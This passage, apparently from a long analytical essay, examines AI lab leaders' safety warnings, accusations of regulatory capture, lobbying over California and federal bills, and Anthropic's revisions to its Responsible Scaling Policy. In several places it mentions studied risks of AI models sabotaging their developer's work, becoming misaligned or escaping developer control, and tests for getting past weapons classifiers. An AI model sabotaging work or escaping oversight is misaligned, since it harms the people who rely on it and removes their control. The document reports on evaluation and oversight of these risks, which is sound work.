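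The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Bill Gates and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed it. Many academics with no company to promote also signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models.

### What critics think the companies gain

Company heads rarely ask governments to require permits, and critics soon asked what the AI lab leaders expected in return. The usual answer is regulatory capture, in which an industry or company shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. But critics make four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

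One claim is that a warning about AI also advertises it, because a system that could end the world must be very capable. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told start-up founders in 2025 that talk of extinction had made certain businesses look more powerful. Ng has interests on both sides of the debate, since he runs a fund that starts AI companies, which might have to work under any new rules, and in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

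Most of the companies that profit most from AI don't spread fear of it, which counts against the claim that fear sells AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology chiefs' public remarks for The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that labs use, had compared AI with a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, without the company warning of doom. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Nvidia can rely on its customers to promote how powerful AI is.

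Altman's record fits the advertising claim better. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". One reader of Lovely's article thought this change was consistent with Altman using the danger to win support for OpenAI and playing it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015.

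The claim with the most political force is that safety rules shut out competitors, especially companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting a "regulatory capture of the AI industry". Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, and a licensing regime could have stopped it. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued similarly that June in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the AI chiefs who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, as opposed to the Baptists who supported it out of conviction. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns stakes in many young AI companies. In 2025 Huang said of Amodei that "he believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", which Anthropic denied. Huang and Anthropic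 also disagree over limits on selling Nvidia's best chips to China, which Anthropic campaigns for.

The economics behind this claim is sound. Suppose that audits and reports cost $20 million a year whatever a firm's size. That is 4 percent of revenue for a firm earning $500 million and 0.04 percent for one earning $50 billion. Legislators can avoid the problem by exempting small firms, and the labs' own proposals usually do. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a threshold protects start-ups, but a challenger whose revenue has just crossed it would still pay 4 percent. It also doesn't help a large company that releases open weights, which cannot recall a model once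 people have downloaded it.

Other critics think warnings about distant dangers distract from present ones or help companies raise money. The Associated Press examined both ideas in September 2026, after Altman and Amodei each said that frontier models were dangerous enough to need independent testing before release. In the resulting report, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers. She said of AI in military technology that "these systems are already used to kill people". Shoker, now a fellow at a research lab in Berkeley, has no obvious commercial stake in the debate.

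The AP also noted that both companies needed to raise more money before selling shares to the public. When an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned that month and called for a pause, both companies took the chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders. The argument that warnings help companies raise money rests mainly on this timing. But warnings can also frighten investors, because a company that wants outsiders to approve its products is telling investors to expect delays and lost sales. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is a fair answer on timing. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

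### Motive and truth

Even if all four claims were true, they would not show that AI is safe, because a person who gains from a warning may still be right. But the person's motive does affect how much the warning alone should persuade a listener.

Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10 percent, then hears a lab leader warn of it. If leaders would give that warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, the listener should raise the estimate to 50 percent. If warnings are good for business, and leaders would therefore give one 60 percent of the time even with no danger, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. If leaders would warn equally often either way, it should stay at 10 percent. The business motive would push the estimate below 10 percent only if it led leaders to warn more often when there is no danger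 than when there is.

The same discount applies to Huang and Andreessen, whose businesses do better when people are not afraid. It doesn't apply to arguments or experiments that others can check, since a researcher who can repeat a test doesn't have to trust whoever ran it first. Lovely also points out that many of the people most worried about AI have no conflict of interest. He quotes an employee of one lab who had privately discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant" and found that "usually it's quite a genuine concern". This account deserves some discount too, because it comes from one anonymous insider vouching for colleagues.

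Discounting what labs say as self-interested is most troublesome for claims about unreleased models. Outsiders can't test these models, so the labs' testimony about them is the most informative available and also the hardest to check.

### What the companies lobbied for, 2022 to 2025

A company's lobbying is a better guide to its motives than its leaders' speeches, because a company that wants strict rules for everyone should support at least some such rules when a legislature is about to vote on them.

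OpenAI was already lobbying in Brussels when Altman addressed the Senate. The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, which *Time* made public the following June, that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. The text that the European Parliament approved did not put general-purpose models in that class, though this doesn't prove that the paper was the reason. Eight days after his testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 is compatible with Altman's call for licences, which he could say were meant for much stronger models, but he was still asking for strict rules on future products and light ones on the products he was selling.

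In 2024 California came close to passing binding rules. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophes. Lovely writes that Google, OpenAI and Meta "all came out hard" against it. LeCun, Ng and Andreessen Horowitz, who had accused OpenAI and Google of wanting such laws, opposed it too.

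This counts against the claim that the big labs want regulation in order to shut out small rivals. A defender of the claim could answer that SB 1047 would not have shut them out, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But then the bill was not the threat to start-ups that its opponents described. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* recalls claims on Twitter that the bill would ban open-source AI, or all AI. Its author expected a bad bill, but after reading Mowshowitz's close study of the text he concluded that people had been misrepresenting "a pretty good bill".

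Anthropic took a middle position. Axios reported in July 2024 that the company did not support the bill as written and had suggested changes that would give the state much less power to act before any harm occurred and drop a proposed new state agency. Wiener accepted several of the changes, and in August Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

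Amodei described his part in the bill in a long post in December 2026, according to a Chinese-language report, 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. So he wrote several possible designs for it himself, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments and called the governor. The post drew nearly 1.9 million views and many angry replies. One critic asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law. The question is reasonable, and Anthropic's amendments did weaken the bill. But if Amodei had wanted to kill it, it would have been easier to join the other large companies in opposing it.

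Altman had changed his view of licensing by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. He may have changed his mind honestly, since the political mood had shifted and Chinese labs had become serious competitors, but his company's interests had moved in the same direction. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz became major donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI laws. Amodei wrote in his December post that Anthropic had funded a counterweight to it.

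Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in California in September 2025 and requires much less than SB 1047. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Much of Silicon Valley fought both SB 53 and a similar New York law called RAISE, according to WIRED. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

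Endorsing SB 53 meant little change for Anthropic, which said it already did most of what the law requires. Anthropic also argued that without the law, labs would have growing incentives to cut their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is the problem in the two-lab example, and the standard remedy is a rule that binds every lab. But a company that already pays for such programmes also benefits when its rivals have to pay for them. Anthropic therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to support SB 53, so its motive can't be inferred from the endorsement.

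### David Sacks's attack on Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of the AI he was helping to build. He described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

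Clark said he found the attack perplexing, and Amodei answered a week later with a public statement. He pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense. He also noted that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and listed Trump administration policies that Anthropic had supported.

Sacks's accusation soon appeared in a leaked draft of an executive order, published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The draft blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws in California and Colorado, and described SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups, and he spoke for an administration that wanted to stop the states from regulating AI. By September 2026 he was co-chairing the president's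 science council and dismissing talk of a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Later events partly supported Sacks's claim about Anthropic's influence. In his December 2026 post, Amodei wrote that after SB 53 became law, the company pressed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also believed it had played a key part in passing what he called the country's strongest law, in Illinois. But most of this happened after Sacks made his accusation, and it doesn't show that the laws hurt start-ups, a charge the exemption in SB 53 answers well.

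### Three proposals for a regulator

In 2026 Anthropic began asking for much stricter rules than the ones it had resisted two years earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei argued that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

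Amodei attributed the change to better evidence. He argued that disclosure was the right first step because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic's own safety policy had shown him the problem, since requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 percent of the compliance work. By June 2026, in his view, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos had proved the danger. The argument is coherent, but it also suits Anthropic, which supported light rules when it was small and strict ones once it could afford to comply with them.

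The essay partly answers Shoker's complaint that present harms are neglected. Amodei also writes about lost jobs and mass surveillance, and he wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. But the power to stop a model would cover only his four catastrophic dangers. He also wants allied democracies to build AI-powered drones together, the kind of use that worries Shoker.

Hassabis and Altman also each proposed a regulator. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the three plans, each modeled on an existing body.

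| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for the new body | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | FINRA, an industry-funded watchdog for American stockbrokers | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites |
| Who would be in charge | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Power over companies | Block or reverse a release | Review models before release, at first only if the company agrees | Certify companies and countries, and limit access to models and markets for those that fail |

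In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away". He told Axios that he wanted the watchdog he proposed to be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Labs would share models with the watchdog up to 30 days before release, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

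Rivals quickly praised the idea. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among the proposal's supporters, and Altman and Musk also welcomed it. Their support is weak evidence that they would accept limits, because a company gives up little by endorsing a review it can decline. An industry-funded watchdog is also easier for the industry to influence.

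OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 was much weaker than Amodei's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it would let an outside evaluator examine a model but not block it. In three years Altman had gone from asking for licences that a regulator could revoke to opposing government approval, and then to supporting an international forum that would certify companies.

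The old worry that rules would hurt smaller competitors applies to all three plans. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The companies also had a newer reason to want formal rules, because the government had twice improvised limits on frontier models that summer, once against Anthropic and once against OpenAI. A company that has been through an improvised ban may prefer a predictable procedure.

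### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was weaker than many safety advocates had expected after Amodei's essay.

The draft would have preempted several state laws and barred states from making their own rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Child-safety and civil-rights laws would have survived. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law SB 315. Anthropic had helped to pass all three. State legislatures and courts would also have lost the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

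To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has criticised Anthropic on other matters too, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

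The requirement that a risk be imminent was a high bar. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of any plot to use it. The harm is foreseeable, yet a court might well decide that it isn't imminent. Anthropic's June framework had no such requirement. It allowed for action against any model that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and it mentioned imminent danger only as a reason for courts to move faster. The two texts differ on other points as well:

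| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a block | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | Only a federal court |
| Outside evaluators | Perhaps licences, government ratings and random assignment to labs | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Overriding state law | Only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Preemption without rules that strong |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews which developers are covered and may make rules | Congress must act |

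The draft would let a lab choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic itself had warned of this in June, calling it "evaluator shopping".

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill sets standards for evaluators and makes a dangerous model easier to block, but it also preempts most of the same state laws as the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the lawmakers' plan the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on the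 risks of automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that a few congressional offices had asked what the June ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the company still believed that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, but that some members of Congress would not vote for any bill that left the states free to regulate. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but thought such a large power needed protection against abuse.

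Cimino also said that the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion came straight from California law. This is true but a weak defence, because SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit an emergency power. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz objects more strongly to the court procedure. He thinks the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters could be impossible to reverse.

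Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect that Anthropic put its business first. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. This charge of self-interest is nearly the opposite of the one Sacks made. He accused Anthropic of seeking rules heavy enough to hurt small rivals, while the draft's critics accused it of seeking rules too light to hurt any lab. The draft fits the critics' accusation much better, since lenient evaluators and a high bar for blocking would help every lab it covered.

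Amodei returned to the subject in December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders talked sensibly about legislation but it was time to judge the company by its actions. By then Amodei had published principles for a stronger law. According to 华尔街见闻, he took responsibility for the draft bill, said its preemption clause was too broad and called it less than a first draft. He wrote that he had not read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real attempt, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. Yet in October Anthropic had told reporters that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The congressional staff who received it had little reason to think that Anthropic would insist on a stronger bill.

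## Anthropic's argument for competing, and the rewriting of its safety policy

Anthropic's leaders want governments to restrain a technology that their company builds and sells. Their justification dates from the company's founding. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had disagreed with OpenAI about how to commercialise AI, and thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with somebody else's. He denied that the group had objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, as some people assumed, and said he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself.

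In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how developers train, test and guard their models. He also thinks that halting AI development is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits are too great to give up. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

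### How the race to the top should work

A careful lab makes only its own models safer, which does little good if its rivals stay careless. The race to the top is meant to make those rivals more careful too. A lab at the frontier develops safety methods and publishes them, so rivals can use them without paying for the research. Its good reputation attracts researchers and customers. Rivals who lose them then have a commercial reason to copy its practices, even if their leaders care little about safety. Amodei says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

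His most concrete example is recruitment. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become "much more interested in X".

This is plausible, since labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates may cite these practices to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about them.

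The best-documented case of copying is the safety framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI released the first version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes of its strategy. It also points to classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic introduced stronger ones against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI added comparable biological safeguards when it launched ChatGPT agent that July.

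The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused all of this, because governments were also pressing for safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and Google DeepMind published its own that month. Still, Anthropic gave the other companies an example to follow, and lawmakers in California and New York later required such documents.

### The price of staying in front

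Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz describes this as two simultaneous races, to superintelligence and to safety, with Anthropic drawing its rivals into both. In the two-lab example, a careful lab had to more than halve the danger per lab to make up for the danger it added by competing. If its presence also speeds up every lab, it has to reduce the danger per lab even further, because less time remains for safety research.

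The practices that spread may also be inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks. Amodei's mechanism favours precautions that job candidates can see and rivals can afford. A classifier is fairly cheap, but a lab that paused for a long time could lose its place at the frontier, and a rival that refused to pause could take its customers. Competition can therefore spread modest precautions while discouraging the most expensive ones.

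Another danger is that a lab can justify almost anything by its need to stay ahead, since more chips, faster research and earlier releases all help to preserve its influence. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode listed recent conduct that he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's talk of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes $500 billion of computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and heavy use of compute to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his September call for the industry to slow down. Critics of the strategy object to such activities even though they are ordinary for a frontier lab.

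Calvin also cited Anthropic's comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, any slowdown that ended Anthropic's lead would be bad for safety. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. The next month he conceded in a footnote that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. He didn't estimate how much less. If a lab in second place had four-fifths of the influence it would have in first, for instance, leading would add only the remaining fifth, which might not justify the resulting acceleration.

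### The 2023 promise to pause

In the original RSP, Anthropic addressed part of this worry by naming conditions under which it would stop racing. If a model crossed a stated capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft, mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill in the details as it learned more.

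Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready. This condition applied to releasing models as well as training them.

Anthropic says the policy worked as a "forcing function": staff built safeguards sooner because they treated them as a condition of launching a model. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considered the cost reasonable. This is some evidence that a self-imposed rule can change a company's behaviour, although Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 requirements without stopping development.

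Several revisions before 2026 loosened the rules. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. A forum commenter complained in *My reading of Anthropic’s ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted* that Anthropic had treated this threshold as only a warning line before formally changing it. The commenter accepted that no model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic had not broken the rule.

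Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the revisions, including lapses that it admitted in 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.2 is harder to defend because it narrowed a requirement just before that requirement first applied. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated ASL-3 eight days later.

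By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the next threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its safety policy.

### Version 3 and the lost commitment

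Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call the February 2026 version the most significant update the policy has had. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause training or withhold the model | Promise to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
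| Acceptable risk | Keep Anthropic's own risk acceptable whatever others do | Carry out the company's own plans, and recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Lists of required controls for each safety level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Safety goals | Requirements for training or release | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and may change |
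| Reporting | Key results from evaluations and deployment | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company still promises to delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

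The second promise is a real constraint, because it commits Anthropic not to race against a careful rival, which the selfish lab in the two-lab example would do. But neither promise applies when several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is the case that worries people most. Both also depend on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project had the same weakness.

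Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not clearly show that it was high. Second, governments had moved towards promoting competition and growth instead of safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. As an example, Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

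The competitive argument got the most attention. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-lab example, by contrast, a lab that stops alone halves the chance of disaster. For Anthropic to be right, its research and influence must prevent more harm than its models add. Its argument for dropping the pause therefore depends on the race to the top, but the change also shows the limits of that race, since Anthropic would not have needed to drop its promise to pause if rivals had matched it.

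In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider all labs' safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. If rivals copied the weaker rule, the result would be the opposite of a race to the top.

Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and had revised it openly before. It also says it could have kept the old structure and quietly defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But a promise to pause is valuable because it should hold even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise before facing that choice. It says the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen",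 so nobody can now find out whether it would have kept the promise.

Anthropic partly addressed the criticism in later versions. In April, it made explicit in version 3.1 that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in early December, Anthropic calls reducing the risks from its models "a top priority" and says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies. A company is always free to consider a pause, so these statements show Anthropic's intentions but don't restrict it.

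Anthropic complies with laws such as SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin objects that this document is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended both the framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

### Goals, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the commitment mainly with public disclosure. It now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work is useful and the test is clear, but Anthropic assessed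 the result itself.

In its risk reports, Anthropic must describe its models' dangers and safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

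Outside review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or Trust can declare that the report omits such information. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, another of Mowshowitz's commentaries, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when that report came out. Employees provide a further check, but fewer are now guaranteed full access. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised all regular staff the unredacted reports, while in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy.

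Anthropic has nevertheless arranged several reviews by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The practice began in October 2025 with a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it expressed reservations about several supporting claims.

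METR (2026) was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a survey of its own staff, that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because its own tests and the model's public record supported the conclusion.

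Anthropic published its next risk report, which runs to 186 pages, in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to it, notes that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Few companies would volunteer either fact, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, found the reports more revealing than he had expected. But the gap also shows the limits of such reports, because a company can't disclose a failure it hasn't noticed.

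METR reviewed two parts of the August report on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. For the part on automated research, METR had much deeper access, including internal data on training and interviews with staff.

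The second review mattered more, because the policy's central threshold depends on the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Crossing it makes a model "highly capable", which triggers the rules on outside review and delay. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It gave a best estimate of just under two but described a higher true figure as "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

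In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In a separate study of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

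At about the same time, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted study, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Just before its stock-market launch that month, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report.

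A range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't show whether a company has passed the threshold of 2. Anthropic had blamed ambiguous thresholds for the failure of its old policy, and the new one has the same problem at the point where its strictest promises begin. METR published its findings more than 11 weeks after the risk report and just over 16 weeks after the date the report covered. A review on that schedule can correct the company's account but can't stop a model already in use.

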